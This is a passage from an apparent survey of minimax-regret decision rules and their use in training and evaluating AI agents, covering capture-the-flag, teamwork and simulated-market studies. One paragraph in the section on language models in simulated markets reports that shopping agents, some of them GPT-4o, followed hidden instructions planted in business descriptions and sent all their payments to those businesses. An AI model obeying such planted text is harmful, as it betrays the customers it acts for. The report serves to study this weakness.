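Another objection is that regret minimisers do have a prior. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, a regret-minimising mixture is always a best response to the least favourable prior, as it was for type L in Apt's game.

The pricing rule for a buyer who values an item between 0 and 1 shows how this works. The regret-minimising seller draws its price from the range between 1/e and 1. The least favourable prior has density 1/(e*v*²) for values *v* from 1/e to 1, and puts the remaining probability of 1/e on a value of exactly 1. For any price *p* in this range, the probability that the buyer accepts is

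1/e + ∫ from *p* to 1 of 1/(e*v*²) d*v* = 1/(e*p*).

The seller's expected revenue, *p* times this probability, is 1/e at every price in the range and less at any price below it. A seller who knew each buyer's value would earn the average value, 2/e, so expected regret is at least 2/e − 1/e = 1/e at any price. The random price has a maximum regret of exactly 1/e, so no other pricing rule can have a lower maximum regret.

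A Bayesian seller with this prior would be equally willing to use the random price or charge 0.50 every time. Renou and Schlag even say that regret guides people in forming probabilities.

The reply is that such a prior is derived from the payoffs and doesn't measure how likely the states are. In the choice between *a* and *b*, the least favourable prior gives state 1 a probability of 5/11, because *a* and *b* then pay the same on average. If the payoff of *a* in state 1 doubles to 12, that probability falls to 5/17. An estimate of the chance of rain should not fall because umbrellas have become more useful. Adding *c* leaves the prior at 5/11 but changes the agent's behaviour. The agent therefore resembles a Bayesian in any single decision, but not over a series of them.

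In *Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty*, Konczer (2025) makes these priors part of the solution of a game. The players share an unknown, such as the weather, and have no information about it. In an *extended equilibrium*, each player's strategy maximises its expected payoff under its own prior, and each player's prior maximises that player's expected regret. Konczer proves that every finite game of this kind has such an equilibrium.

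In his example, an attacking general chooses between a hill route and a valley route, and a defending general chooses which route to guard. In calm weather, the defender wins only by guarding the right route. In a storm, an army that attacks through the hills is lost whatever the defender does.

| | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the hills | 29.3% | 58.6% |
| Prior probability of calm weather | 70.7% | 41.4% |
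| Own expected chance of winning | 58.6% | 29.3% |

Each general's prior puts more weight on the weather that favours the other side. Their expected chances of winning add up to only about 88 per cent, although one of them must win. No common prior leads to these strategies, because under a common prior the defender would guard the hills exactly as often as the attacker chose the valley.

Clifton worried that AI agents with different priors would misjudge each other. The generals' priors differ too, but they follow from payoffs that both generals know, so each general can calculate the other's prior. This wouldn't work if the payoffs were unknown. Konczer's model covers uncertainty about a shared fact, not about the players' objectives.

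Konczer also proves that a player's prior never gives a single state probability 1 unless some action is best for that player in every state, but it can give a state probability 0. If one action yields 1 in the first of three states, another yields 1 in the third and neither yields anything in the second, the prior is 1/2, 0 and 1/2. The second state gets probability 0 even if it is by far the most likely, because the player's choice makes no difference there and so can't cause regret.

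A least favourable prior over types also doesn't protect an agent that is wrong about how each type behaves. *You've Got to Be Efficient* (Adusumilli, 2026) separates the two problems for statistical decisions. It handles uncertainty about the prior by searching for the least favourable one, and doubt about the model that connects each state to the data by adjusting the losses exponentially, so that large losses count for more.

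### Why not simply adopt a prior?

Manski recounts that in 1954 Savage derived expected-utility maximisation from a set of axioms and argued that rationality means obeying them. An agent that obeys them acts as if it had a prior. On this view, the buyer of parts should settle on a probability that the seller's cost is low and revise it as evidence comes in.

The usual objection to choosing a prior is that the initial probabilities would be arbitrary. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, describe a delivery robot that has fallen down some stairs with 1,000 cupcakes. Either one or ten of them are broken, and the client will tolerate only one. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or stop and check, which lowers its utility by 4,999.

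| Action | Payoff if 1 is broken | Payoff if 10 are broken | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

The robot should continue if it assigns a probability of 51 per cent to there being one broken cupcake, check at 50 per cent, and go back at 49 per cent. Halpern and Leung ask what would justify choosing any of these probabilities over the others. A robot that minimises maximum regret checks without needing to assign a probability.

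Renou and Schlag add that Bayesian theory doesn't explain where initial probabilities come from, and that people often struggle to settle on one set. They point to a paradox that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely, so no single prior fits both choices.

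These replies have force only while evidence is missing, so a better test of a rule is what an agent does with data.

Manski applies the rules to a choice between an existing treatment with a known success rate and a new one with an unknown rate, after a trial of the new one. A maximin planner keeps the existing treatment whatever the trial shows, because the new one might still be worse. Savage called this kind of result absurd in 1951. A planner who minimises maximum regret comes close to choosing the treatment with the higher observed success rate.

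Suppose the existing treatment works half the time and the trial has one patient. Without the trial, choosing between the treatments by coin toss has a maximum regret of 0.25. Adopting the new treatment only if the trial patient recovers lowers maximum regret to about 0.06. The maximin planner's regret can reach 0.5, because the new treatment might always work.

An agent can minimise regret and still use evidence, but it needs some assumption about which cases the evidence is relevant to. Manski notes a result by Stoye in which a regret-minimising planner ignores the data completely. This happens when patients differ along a continuous scale, such as an exact blood reading, and the planner assumes nothing about how patients with different readings compare. No trial patient then exactly matches the next patient to be treated, so the trial provides no information about that patient. For the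 same reason, a buyer that treats every seller as unique would learn nothing from past sellers.

### Between one prior and all of them

An agent that knows something about the probabilities, but not their exact values, can use a set of priors. It calculates each option's expected regret under every prior in the set and chooses the option or mixture whose largest expected regret is smallest. This rule, called *minimax expected regret*, is the same as minimax regret if the set contains every possible prior, and the same as maximising expected utility if it contains only one. Renou and Schlag's players, who are unsure of each other's strategies with probability ε, use sets of this kind, and Aggarwal and How combine regret over types with partial probabilities.

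In the choice between *a* and *b*, suppose the agent knows that state 1 has a probability of at least 40 per cent. It still chooses *a* with probability 6/11, because the least favourable prior, about 45 per cent, is consistent with what it knows. If it learns that the probability is at least 50 per cent, it always chooses *a*. Partial information has no effect here until it excludes the least favourable prior, and then the agent's behaviour changes abruptly.

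Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, object that any such set draws a sharp line between priors that count fully and priors that don't count at all. Using a set can also prevent learning. In their example, a coin's chance of landing heads is somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent. If an agent updates each prior in the set separately, then after 100 tosses it still considers every chance in that range possible for the next toss, even if all 100 landed heads.

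One approach is to give each prior a weight between 0 and 1 and multiply the expected regret under that prior by its weight. After each observation, the agent adjusts the weights according to how well each prior predicted the observation, then rescales them so that the highest is 1.

Suppose a passer-by tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The chance of this is 90 per cent if one cupcake is broken, but only about 35 per cent if ten are. Both hypotheses started with a weight of 1, and the weight of the second drops to about 0.39. The weighted maximum regret of continuing falls from 10,000 to about 3,900, while that of checking stays at 4,999, so the robot continues. Hearing that about the first 74 were intact would have been enough. Without weights, the robot would still stop to check after hearing that 990 were intact.

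As evidence accumulates, the agent's choices approach those of a Bayesian who knows the true distribution. Halpern and Leung warn that this method of updating is suitable only if the process generating the observations is stable. If someone tosses a different coin in each round, earlier tosses may not help predict the next. A counterpart whose developer keeps changing it poses the same problem.

### Changes of plan

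An agent that acts in several steps can also come to disagree with its earlier plan. Halpern and Leung give the example of a student who has two days before an exam that may be hard or easy. She can study on both days, play on the first and study on the second, or play on both. With the payoffs below, she reverses her plan without learning anything.

| Plan | Payoff if the exam is hard | Payoff if the exam is easy | Maximum regret at the start | Maximum regret after a day of play |
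|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study on both days | 12 | 0 | 9 | no longer possible |
| Play, then study | 5 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Play on both days | 3 | 9 | 9 | 2 |

At the start, playing and then studying has the smallest maximum regret. By the second day she can no longer study on both days, so she stops comparing her options with that plan. Playing again now has the smaller maximum regret, so she never studies. Her ranking changes because an option has disappeared, which is the reverse of the effect of *c*.

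If the student keeps the lost plan in the comparison, the figures stay at 7 and 9, and she studies as planned. Halpern and Leung prove that an agent that does this never reverses its plans as long as it learns nothing new. Caring about lost opportunities makes the student more consistent here, although many decision theorists regard it as irrational.

New information can cause reversals even if no option disappears. In Ellsberg's urn, suppose an agent chooses between betting 1 on "blue or yellow" and betting 1 on "red or yellow". The first bet loses only if the ball is red, so its expected regret is exactly 1/3 of the prize. The second loses only if the ball is blue, and its expected regret could be as high as 2/3 of the prize, so the agent chooses the first bet.

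Someone then tells the agent that the ball isn't yellow. If all 60 other balls are yellow, the ball must be red, so the first bet's expected regret could now be as high as 1. The second bet's is still at most 2/3, so an agent that updates each prior separately would now prefer the second bet. Both bets win if the ball is yellow, so the choice between them matters only when it isn't, which is exactly when the agent would change its mind.

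An agent that maximises expected utility never reverses itself in this way. Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton showed in 1993 that, under minimal assumptions, only such agents are sure to avoid this. Later work found exceptions for agents whose sets of priors are *rectangular*, meaning that the set combines every possible view about what the agent will learn with every possible view about what follows from it. The urn's set isn't rectangular. To make it rectangular, the agent would have to consider it possible that every ball is red, although it knows that only 30 are. Halpern and Leung note that real problems often don't meet this condition.

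An agent with no probabilities meets this condition, because its set contains every prior. Agents with partial information about their counterparts are therefore more exposed to this kind of reversal than agents with none. An agent that foresees a reversal can avoid it by committing to its original plan, if it has the means.

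## Can AI agents be trained to minimise regret over unknown counterparts?

The student with an exam could compare all three plans, but an agent that acts over many steps has too many plans to list, as the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma showed. Developers often train such agents by *reinforcement learning*. The agent plays a game many times and adjusts its *policy*, the rule that picks its actions from what it has observed, to earn more reward. Training an agent to minimise regret this way is difficult because a game reveals the agent's payoff but not its regret.

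### A benchmark for every type

When a team fails to find a hidden flag, its regret depends on how often the best policy for the flag's actual location would have succeeded. To measure this, the developer has to train a separate policy for every place the flag could be, and retrain them all whenever the defenders change how they play.

Ordinary equilibrium solvers don't need these benchmarks. Counterfactual regret minimisation treats a hidden type as a chance event with known probabilities and breaks a large game into small updates at each decision point. Aggarwal and How say that nobody knows whether regret over types can be broken up the same way.

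Training is still feasible because ordinary reinforcement learning can minimise expected regret when the probabilities of the types are fixed. In that case the average benchmark is a constant, so the policy with the lowest expected regret is also the one with the highest expected payoff. After training, the developer raises the probability of the types with the most regret and trains again.

Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, supplied much of the theory. In their model an agent faces an unknown task μ and chooses a policy π, while Nature chooses a distribution β over tasks. If *U*(π, μ) is the policy's expected payoff and *U**(μ) is the best possible payoff in that task, the expected regret is

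*L*(π, β) = Σ β(μ) · [*U**(μ) − *U*(π, μ)].

They prove that

min over π of max over β of *L*(π, β) = max over β of min over π of *L*(π, β)

if there are finitely many tasks, states and actions, the rewards are known and the game has a fixed length. Nature therefore gains nothing by seeing the policy before it chooses the distribution. The proof treats a randomised policy as a lottery over definite ones, which makes expected regret linear in each side's probabilities. This extends the least favourable prior to agents that act many times and learn along the way.

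Learning can greatly reduce regret. Suppose the players in Apt's game meet twice, and player 1 takes its dominant action both times. If player 2 is type L, it can play C with probability 2/3 in the first round and copy player 1's first action in the second. Its maximum regret over both rounds is still 2/3, as in a single round, because it makes no mistake in the second.

The theorem requires regret to be measured against a player that knows the task, because otherwise the order of moves can matter. Suppose type L were instead compared with a player that knew only the probabilities of U and B. If Nature chose those probabilities first, type L could match that player and have no regret. If type L chose first, Nature could respond by making one type certain, and type L's regret would again be 2/3.

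Kleine Buening and colleagues use regret instead of payoff because Nature could otherwise choose tasks in which every policy gets zero payoff and the agent learns nothing. Such tasks carry no regret, so a Nature that maximises regret does not choose them. In their experiments, policies trained this way were more robust than those trained on a uniform prior.

### Giving rare types less weight

Aggarwal and How apply these ideas to their capture-the-flag game, in which the Blue team searches for a flag whose location only the Red team knows. In equilibrium, Blue minimises its maximum regret over the possible locations, while Red minimises Blue's payoff at each location.

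Only Blue minimises regret, because Blue has no hidden type for Red to guard against. This makes the game a special case of Hyafil and Boutilier's model. If both agents hid their objectives, each would need benchmarks for every type of the other.

Blue's maximum regret may come from a site that the defenders hardly ever use. Aggarwal and How therefore add a version that uses a rough prior and a threshold, such as 15 per cent. Any group of types whose total probability under the prior is at or below the threshold must stay at or below it. All other probabilities can change freely. Blue then minimises its largest expected regret over the distributions that meet these conditions, so rare types still count but their weight is limited.

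In one example, five types have prior probabilities of 35, 35, 15, 12 and 3 per cent, and the threshold is 12 per cent. The probabilities of the last two types are capped at 12 per cent each, but the third can rise from 15 per cent to 100. A small difference in a rough prior can therefore decide whether a type's probability is capped.

The change can also alter a player's behaviour. Suppose type L in Apt's game thinks about 10 per cent of its opponents are type U, and sets the threshold at 15 per cent. Always playing C gives it a regret of 1 against U and none against B, so its expected regret is at most 0.15. It therefore plays C every time instead of two times in three. If all its opponents are type U, its regret is 1 per encounter instead of 2/3.

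Aggarwal and How compare this version with a rule that maximises the worst expected payoff over the same distributions. In an example with three types, their version earns more than the payoff rule on average across those distributions (0.735 against 0.696) but less in the worst case (0.435 against 0.627).

### From a programme to a training loop

To look for an equilibrium, Aggarwal and How choose both sides' probabilities together. Let *y* be Blue's mixture, *x*(θ) Red's mixture for site θ, *V* Blue's expected payoff and δ a cap on regret. Without the adjustment for rare types, the programme minimises δ subject to

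- *V*(*x*(θ), *j*; θ) − *V*(*x*(θ), *y*; θ) ≤ δ for every Blue policy *j* and every site θ,
- *V*(*x*(θ), *y*; θ) ≤ *V*(*k*, *y*; θ) for every Red policy *k* and every site θ.

The first condition limits Blue's regret, and the second makes Red's defence a best response. Because *V* multiplies Red's probabilities by Blue's, the programme is bilinear and hard to solve.

The programme doesn't require Blue's mixture to be a best response to Red's, so it might select one that Blue would want to change once Red's plan was settled. The solution gives a lower bound on the regret in any equilibrium, but may not be an equilibrium. Aggarwal and How check whether it is one afterwards by calculating how much each side could still improve.

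A *semidefinite relaxation* makes the programme tractable. It replaces each product of two probabilities with a new variable and arranges these variables in a matrix. If the variables are true products, the matrix has rank one, so every row is a multiple of every other. Dropping the rank-one requirement leaves a convex problem that standard software can solve, but the solution may contain values that no actual probabilities could produce.

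In the example with three types, the matrix had rank three, so the relaxation was not exact. The mixture that Aggarwal and How recovered from it still had a worst-case expected regret of 0.6411, compared with 0.6408 for the exact best response. This was an easy test, because Red had only one action.

A large game has too many policies for even the relaxed programme, so Aggarwal and How build up a small collection of policies for each team:

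1. They play every Red policy against every Blue policy at every site and record the payoffs.
2. They solve the resulting small game with the relaxed programme.
3. They train a new Red policy against Blue's mixture.
4. They train new Blue policies against Red's mixture, and repeatedly shift the site probabilities towards the distribution that gives Blue the most regret.
5. They add the useful new policies to the collections and start again.

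For a finite game, this loop provably ends at an equilibrium if every step is exact and the benchmark covers every policy Blue could use. The practical version uses only the best policies found so far as benchmarks, which avoids a separate training run for each site but loses the guarantee. Suppose the best known policy captures the left flag 20 per cent of the time, while an undiscovered one would capture it 80 per cent. A policy that succeeds 15 per cent of the time then appears to fall short by 5 percentage points when it actually falls short by 65. The loop therefore puts little training into the left flag and may never find the better policy.

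### Results in capture the flag

In the main experiment, three Blue agents attack and two Red agents defend on a map with a flag at the end of one of three corridors. Blue's rough prior is 10 per cent for the left flag, 35 per cent for the right and 55 per cent for the middle, and the threshold is 15 per cent. Blue earns 1 for a capture and −1 if time runs out.

Aggarwal and How trained Blue with four objectives against three fixed Red strategies, and repeated the set 24 times. That makes 288 training runs of 3 million steps each for a game with three types. The table compares the version that limits rare types with the other objectives. The figures are differences in worst-case expected regret over the permitted distributions, so a negative number means that version had lower regret. "Unclear" means that the 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero.

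| Equilibrium from which Red's strategy comes | Compared with training on the prior | Compared with minimax regret over all sites | Compared with maximising worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Nash | −0.183 | −0.628 | +0.013 (unclear) |
| Minimax regret | −0.146 | −0.039 (unclear) | +0.033 (unclear) |
| Minimax regret with rare types limited | −0.155 | −0.059 | +0.005 (unclear) |

A capture is worth 2 more than a failure, so a difference of 0.183 corresponds to about 9 percentage points in the capture rate. The improvement over training on the prior holds on average, but against the second Red strategy it appeared in only 14 of the 24 repetitions.

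Across the permitted distributions, the average payoff differed from that of prior-trained teams by less than 0.01, and the confidence intervals for the differences all included zero. But that average covers many distributions unlike the prior, so it doesn't measure how much payoff Blue gives up if the prior is accurate.

The large advantage over plain minimax regret in the first row should also be read with care, because Aggarwal and How measure regret only over distributions in which the left flag has a probability of at most 15 per cent. Plain minimax regret also covers the case where the left flag is certain. In one run, it trained mostly on that flag in 13 of its 14 stages and ended with a regret of 1.154 by this measure, compared with 0.332 for the version that limits rare types. The result shows that preparing for a rare type can increase regret when that type stays rare, but not how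 the two methods would compare if the left flag became common.

On the first map, minimising regret had no consistent advantage over maximising the worst-case payoff. Aggarwal and How then designed a second map to distinguish the two objectives. They moved the middle flag deeper into its corridor, where even the best policy did poorly, and brought the right flag closer. Training for the worst-case payoff concentrated on the middle flag, where payoffs were lowest, while training for regret concentrated on the right flag, where a better policy could gain more. Against the one Red strategy they tested, the regret-trained team had 0.065 less worst-case regret and a slightly higher average payoff, but its worst-case payoff was 0.044 lower.

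These experiments cover half of one pass through the loop, in which Blue learned while Red stayed the same. They don't show that the loop reaches an equilibrium, or how Blue would do against a Red team that learned in response. The benchmarks were the best policies that any of the four objectives had produced in the same repetition. All runs began from copies of one scripted search strategy, and a different starting point might change the comparison.

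### Working with unfamiliar partners

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) apply regret to *ad hoc teamwork*, in which an agent has to cooperate with partners it has never met. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, they train an agent with a collection of partners and adjust how often it meets each one. One version pairs the agent more often with partners with whom it has high regret, and another with those with whom it gets the lowest reward.

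Villin and colleagues tested the method in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma and in a video game in which two cooks prepare soup. In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players earn 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. For testing, they used variants of the training partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma and separately trained partners in the cooking game.

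| How the agent trained | Dilemma: worst regret | Dilemma: average payoff | Cooking: worst regret | Cooking: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 4.35 | 7.96 | 248 | 172 |
| Highest worst-case payoff | 9.00 | 8.34 | 266 | 196 |
| All partners equally often | 5.63 | 8.07 | 327 | 151 |
| With copies of itself | 9.65 | 6.49 | 368 | 117 |

In the dilemma, regret training gave the lowest worst-case regret but slightly reduced average payoff. The agent trained for the worst-case payoff mostly defected, because its worst partner always defected. Its regret was 9, the difference between the payoff of 12 for three rounds of mutual cooperation and 3 for three rounds of mutual defection. But an untrained agent that acted at random had a worst-case regret of 5.20, less than one point higher than the regret-trained agent's.

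In the cooking game, training for the worst-case payoff did better overall. The two methods' worst regrets with the new partners differed by less than the margin of error, and the payoff method had the higher average score. On a separate set of standard test scenarios, its worst-case regret was much lower, at 118 compared with 187. Villin and colleagues suggest that inaccurate benchmarks may explain this. They estimated each benchmark with 10 million steps of training, so benchmarks for the ten training partners alone would take 100 million steps, compared with a limit of 40 million for training the agent. For a task this complex, an agent trained on a simpler objective may therefore have less regret than one trained to minimise it.

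*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) generates new partners during training instead of using a fixed collection. One program looks for teammates with whom the agent has high regret, and the agent then learns to work with them. The idea comes from research that generates training environments by searching for those in which an agent has the most room to improve.

A program rewarded only for causing regret can produce teammates that sabotage the agent, such as a cook that works well with its ideal partner but blocks the kitchen as soon as anyone else makes an unfamiliar move. The agent would have high regret but learn little about cooperation. Wang and colleagues therefore add a reward for the teammate's score with its best partner, multiplied by a weight λ. Suppose the best possible team scores 100 and the worst result with the agent is 0. Every generated teammate must then be able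 to score at least 50 with some partner if λ is 1, and at least 75 if λ is 3.

That still doesn't prevent sabotage in situations that arise only with the agent, so Wang and colleagues apply the same requirement to every situation reached in training. They report that these agents did significantly better with unfamiliar teammates than agents trained by existing methods did, in the cooking game and in a game where players gather food together.

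The requirement suits teams with a shared goal, but it would be a mistake in a market or a dispute, where a counterpart may gain by obstructing the agent. A developer who excluded obstructive counterparts from training would have no evidence about the agent's regret against them.

### Counterparts outside the training set

Training can limit regret against the types of counterpart it includes, to the extent that the benchmarks and the search for policies are accurate. Villin and colleagues also prove that if every new partner's behaviour is within a distance *d* of some training partner's, the maximum regret rises by less than *d* · *T*² · *r*, where *T* is the number of rounds and *r* is the largest payoff in a round.

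This guarantee is weak even in the paper's own small example. In the dilemma, *d* was 0.5, which lets a partner's probability of cooperating differ by up to 25 percentage points from that of a training partner. With three rounds and a largest payoff of 5, the formula allows regret to rise by 22.5, which is more than the 15 a player could possibly earn in the whole game. Regret actually rose much less, from 3.79 with the training partners to 4.35 with the new ones. The guarantee does not cover a partner that resembles nobody in training.

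Counterparts can also change because of what the agent has learned. Villin and colleagues' partners could react to earlier moves, as tit for tat does, but they followed fixed rules. In the two-round version of Apt's game, type L learned to copy player 1's first action. A player 1 of type U that discovers this can play C in the first round and D in the second. The false signal lowers its first-round payoff by 1, but it then gets 3 instead of 1 in the second round because type L plays C. Type L's regret rises from 2/3 to 5/3, even though type U was in the training set. The developer could add this strategy to the training set, but type U could then look for another. Aggarwal and How's full loop trains Red as well as Blue, which could expose such strategies before deployment, but their experiments stop before Red learns anything.

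## Do deployed AI systems fit these concepts?

The agents that hunted for flags and cooked soup limited their regret because researchers trained them to. AI systems built for other purposes may not choose as regret minimisers would, even if their developers lack usable probabilities for what counterparts want. An agent's offers come from its training, so a developer's ignorance about the other side doesn't by itself make the agent minimise regret.

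### Where agents of different owners meet

Software agents with different owners have competed for years in online advertising and retail. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads use algorithms, and that many marketplaces offer them to participants. Developers in these markets can estimate a prior from records they collect. Some may know much more. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, cite a lawsuit in which the US Department of Justice alleges that RealPage's rent-setting software lets landlords share confidential information and align their rents. If the allegation is right, those landlords know far more about their rivals than a pre-Bayesian player does.

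Records don't guarantee accurate beliefs about counterparts. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) studied search advertising on Microsoft's Bing. They doubt that bidders have correct beliefs about one another in a market where advertisers start new campaigns every day and the platform keeps running experiments.

Agents built on language models are newer, and there is less evidence that they deal with each other outside experiments. In October 2025, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al.) reported that shopping agents and customer-service agents both existed, but that their designers assumed a human on the other side. By then Google had released one protocol for communication between agents and another for payments, the second developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. The next year, *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*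 (Ahmed, Cai et al.) described trade by agents as moving from concept to deployed infrastructure. Both papers describe preparations rather than completed deals, and their lead researchers work for Microsoft and Visa, which stand to gain from such markets.

Bansal and colleagues explain that a customer's agent does not know at first which businesses can fill an order or at what price, and that a business's agent does not know the customer's budget or preferences. Harsanyi's model can handle this private information if someone supplies probabilities. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, however, the customer's agent receives the average price of the items it wants.

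The claim that agents have no prior over their counterparts' objectives is weak for busy markets with long records and stronger for first meetings between new kinds of agent. Clifton's argument that separate developers won't arrive at the same prior applies to both cases, but it is based on reasoning about incentives and computation, not on a survey of what developers know.

### A prior that nobody wrote down

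Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a buying agent on the parts purchase with two possible seller costs, and 60 per cent of the simulated sellers happen to have a cost of 20. Offering 20 earns 42 on average and offering 60 earns 30, so an agent trained for average reward learns to offer 20 every time. If only 30 per cent of the simulated sellers had a cost of 20, offering 20 would earn 21 on average, and the agent would learn to offer 60.

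Either way, the agent acts like Harsanyi's buyer with a definite *q*. Even if the developer chose the simulated sellers for convenience and has no opinion about real ones, the agent still has a prior, and it loses money when that prior is wrong. An agent trained on the first group and released into a market like the second earns 21 per purchase when it could earn 30. To remove the prior, the developer has to change what the training rewards, as Aggarwal and How did.

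Nobody chose the mix of counterparts that a language model learned from. Its training text shows people haggling, accepting bad deals and walking away, in proportions that nobody measured. Bansal and colleagues worry that such models inherit human biases from this text. Ahmed and colleagues guarded against a related problem when they tested language models as sellers. They labelled product features A, B and C, because a name such as "screen size" might bring in expectations from training, and they kept customers and rivals anonymous for similar reasons.

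Human habits could resemble regret minimisation, since minimax regret fits people's behaviour in some experiments, though not in others. An AI model that copied people faithfully would therefore fit minimax regret only sometimes.

### Language models in simulated markets

Bansal and colleagues built an artificial market in which each customer and each business has its own language-model agent. The customers' agents shop for meals or building work by searching a catalogue, sending messages, receiving proposals and paying. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer values an order only if it includes every requested item and amenity, and the customer's agent is told to find the cheapest business that offers them all.

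When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. But every model strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, choosing it between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. Even in the setting where it was least biased, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent.

None of the rules in the earlier sections recommends accepting the first proposal right away. Suppose the first proposal costs $12 and later ones could cost anywhere from $8 to $15. If the first stays open, an agent that waits can still accept it, so waiting carries no regret, while accepting at once risks a regret of $4. Maximin gives no reason to hurry either. A prior does so only if the agent thinks delay is harmful or the business will withdraw its proposal. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents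 settle for the first acceptable offer without really comparing offers.

The agents also differed in how far they trusted the other side. Some businesses inserted false claims or hidden instructions into their descriptions. Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the businesses that planted instructions. A shopping agent that counted dishonest businesses as a possible type would have to allow for the chance that such text was false. GPT-4o and the two small models were not given a list of types, but they behaved as if they had one that left out dishonest businesses.

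Ahmed and colleagues' test, Bazaar, is closer to the pricing problems. One language model competes with three simple rival programs to sell to 24 simulated customers over about 79 rounds. In each round, it chooses one of 125 product versions and a price for each customer. The test gives the model its own costs, but not what the customers value or its rivals' costs. After each sale, the test reveals only the winner, the version and the price.

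Ahmed and colleagues set the customers' values themselves, so they can calculate what the best possible offer would have earned, given what the customer wanted and what the rivals offered. The gap between that amount and actual earnings is regret in nearly the same sense as in a pre-Bayesian game. They divide this regret between the two mistakes that Bergemann and Schlag's seller tries to balance: losing a sale that a better offer would have won, and winning a sale at too low a price.

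| Seller | Total profit | Share of sales won | Profit per sale won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, very high effort | $2,976 | 67.8% | $2.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | $2,614 | 77.9% | $1.83 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | $1,936 | 76.0% | $1.38 |
| Thompson sampling | $1,426 | 66.4% | $1.17 |
| EXP4 | $1,023 | 35.5% | $1.57 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning effort | $266 | 36.2% | $0.40 |

Even the best model earned less than a third of the ideal profit. Two of the sellers in the table are conventional learning algorithms. Thompson sampling starts with a prior about how well each choice will do and updates it after every result, while EXP4 is designed to keep external regret low whatever the customers do. Here Thompson sampling earned more than EXP4, and 12 of the 21 language-model settings earned more than both.

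More reasoning made the models lose fewer sales but underprice more of the ones they won. An agent that reliably balanced its largest possible losses wouldn't swap one mistake for the other when given longer to think. But the total shortfall can't show whether a model minimises maximum regret, because Ahmed and colleagues told the models to maximise profit and added up regret over the customers who actually appeared. Minimax regret depends instead on the worst customer that might appear, however rare.

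GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.5 raised their share of sales by 46 and 40 percentage points over the first 30 rounds, faster than the other models. Half of the customers then changed their tastes without warning, and both models ended about 19 points below their earlier peaks and did not recover. This is how agents behave when they rely on estimates from experience rather than guard equally against every taste a customer might have. But the set-up encourages such estimates by making the model write down its beliefs about a customer after every auction.

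### Low external regret is a different achievement

Much of the research on regret in real and artificial agents concerns external regret, which is measured against the best fixed action in hindsight. In the purchase of parts, low external regret is usually evidence against minimax regret over types, although it is easily mistaken for support.

If the buyer deals with a new seller in every round, 60 per cent of sellers have low costs, and each seller accepts any price that covers its cost, the best fixed offer is 20.

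| Buyer's rule | Average payoff per round | External regret per round | Maximum regret over types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always offer 20 | 42 | 0 | 30 |
| Always offer 60 | 30 | 12 | 40 |
| Minimax-regret mixture | 36.9 | 5.1 | 17.1 |

The buyer that always offers 20 has no external regret, but its maximum regret over types is well above the lowest achievable. The minimax-regret buyer loses about 5.1 per round compared with the best fixed offer, and this loss never shrinks because the buyer keeps guarding against high-cost sellers, however rarely it meets one. Its external regret would vanish only if exactly 3/7 of the sellers had low costs, when both offers earn 30. With any other share of low-cost sellers, a buyer whose external regret falls to zero isn't playing the minimax-regret strategy.

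The two kinds of regret are the same when the buyer meets the same seller every time, because the best fixed offer in hindsight is then also the best offer for that seller's type. A buyer that learns the seller's cost will have low regret by both measures, whether or not it is Bayesian.

Hartline calls the absence of external regret a lower bound on rationality, since a player that always gives its best response also satisfies it. Simple algorithms can get there without knowing anything about types. One of them, *exponential weights*, chooses at random but favours actions that have paid well so far. With *k* actions, payoffs between 0 and *h* and a suitable learning rate, its average external regret after *n* rounds is at most

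2*h* √(ln *k* / *n*).

For a buyer with two offers and payoffs of up to 70, that is about 3.7 per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.37 after 100,000, if the buyer finds out after each round what both offers would have earned. In the market above, the buyer would learn to almost always offer 20.

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured external regret in language models, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each round, a model saw the past losses of every action and gave the probability that it would choose each one next. The researchers used random losses, losses with a trend and repeated games between models, including 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. They did not ask the models to minimise regret. In most cases, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrank. GPT-4 sometimes did better than standard algorithms.

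The models failed when the losses were harder to predict. In one sequence, Park and colleagues waited for GPT-4 to state its probabilities for two actions, then gave the likelier action a loss of 10 and the other a loss of 0. A player that puts 70 per cent on one action has an expected loss of 7 per round. The better fixed action loses at most 5 on average, so the player's regret grows by at least 2 per round. To avoid this, the player must keep its probabilities close to even. Hartline similarly proves that any algorithm that never randomises can be made to fail. Because a player may also have to randomise to limit external regret, randomising alone is not evidence that it is minimising regret over types.

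These experiments did not include types, meaning a list of objectives that the other players might have. A model received the past losses for each action, but without such a list nobody could calculate its regret over the possible objectives.

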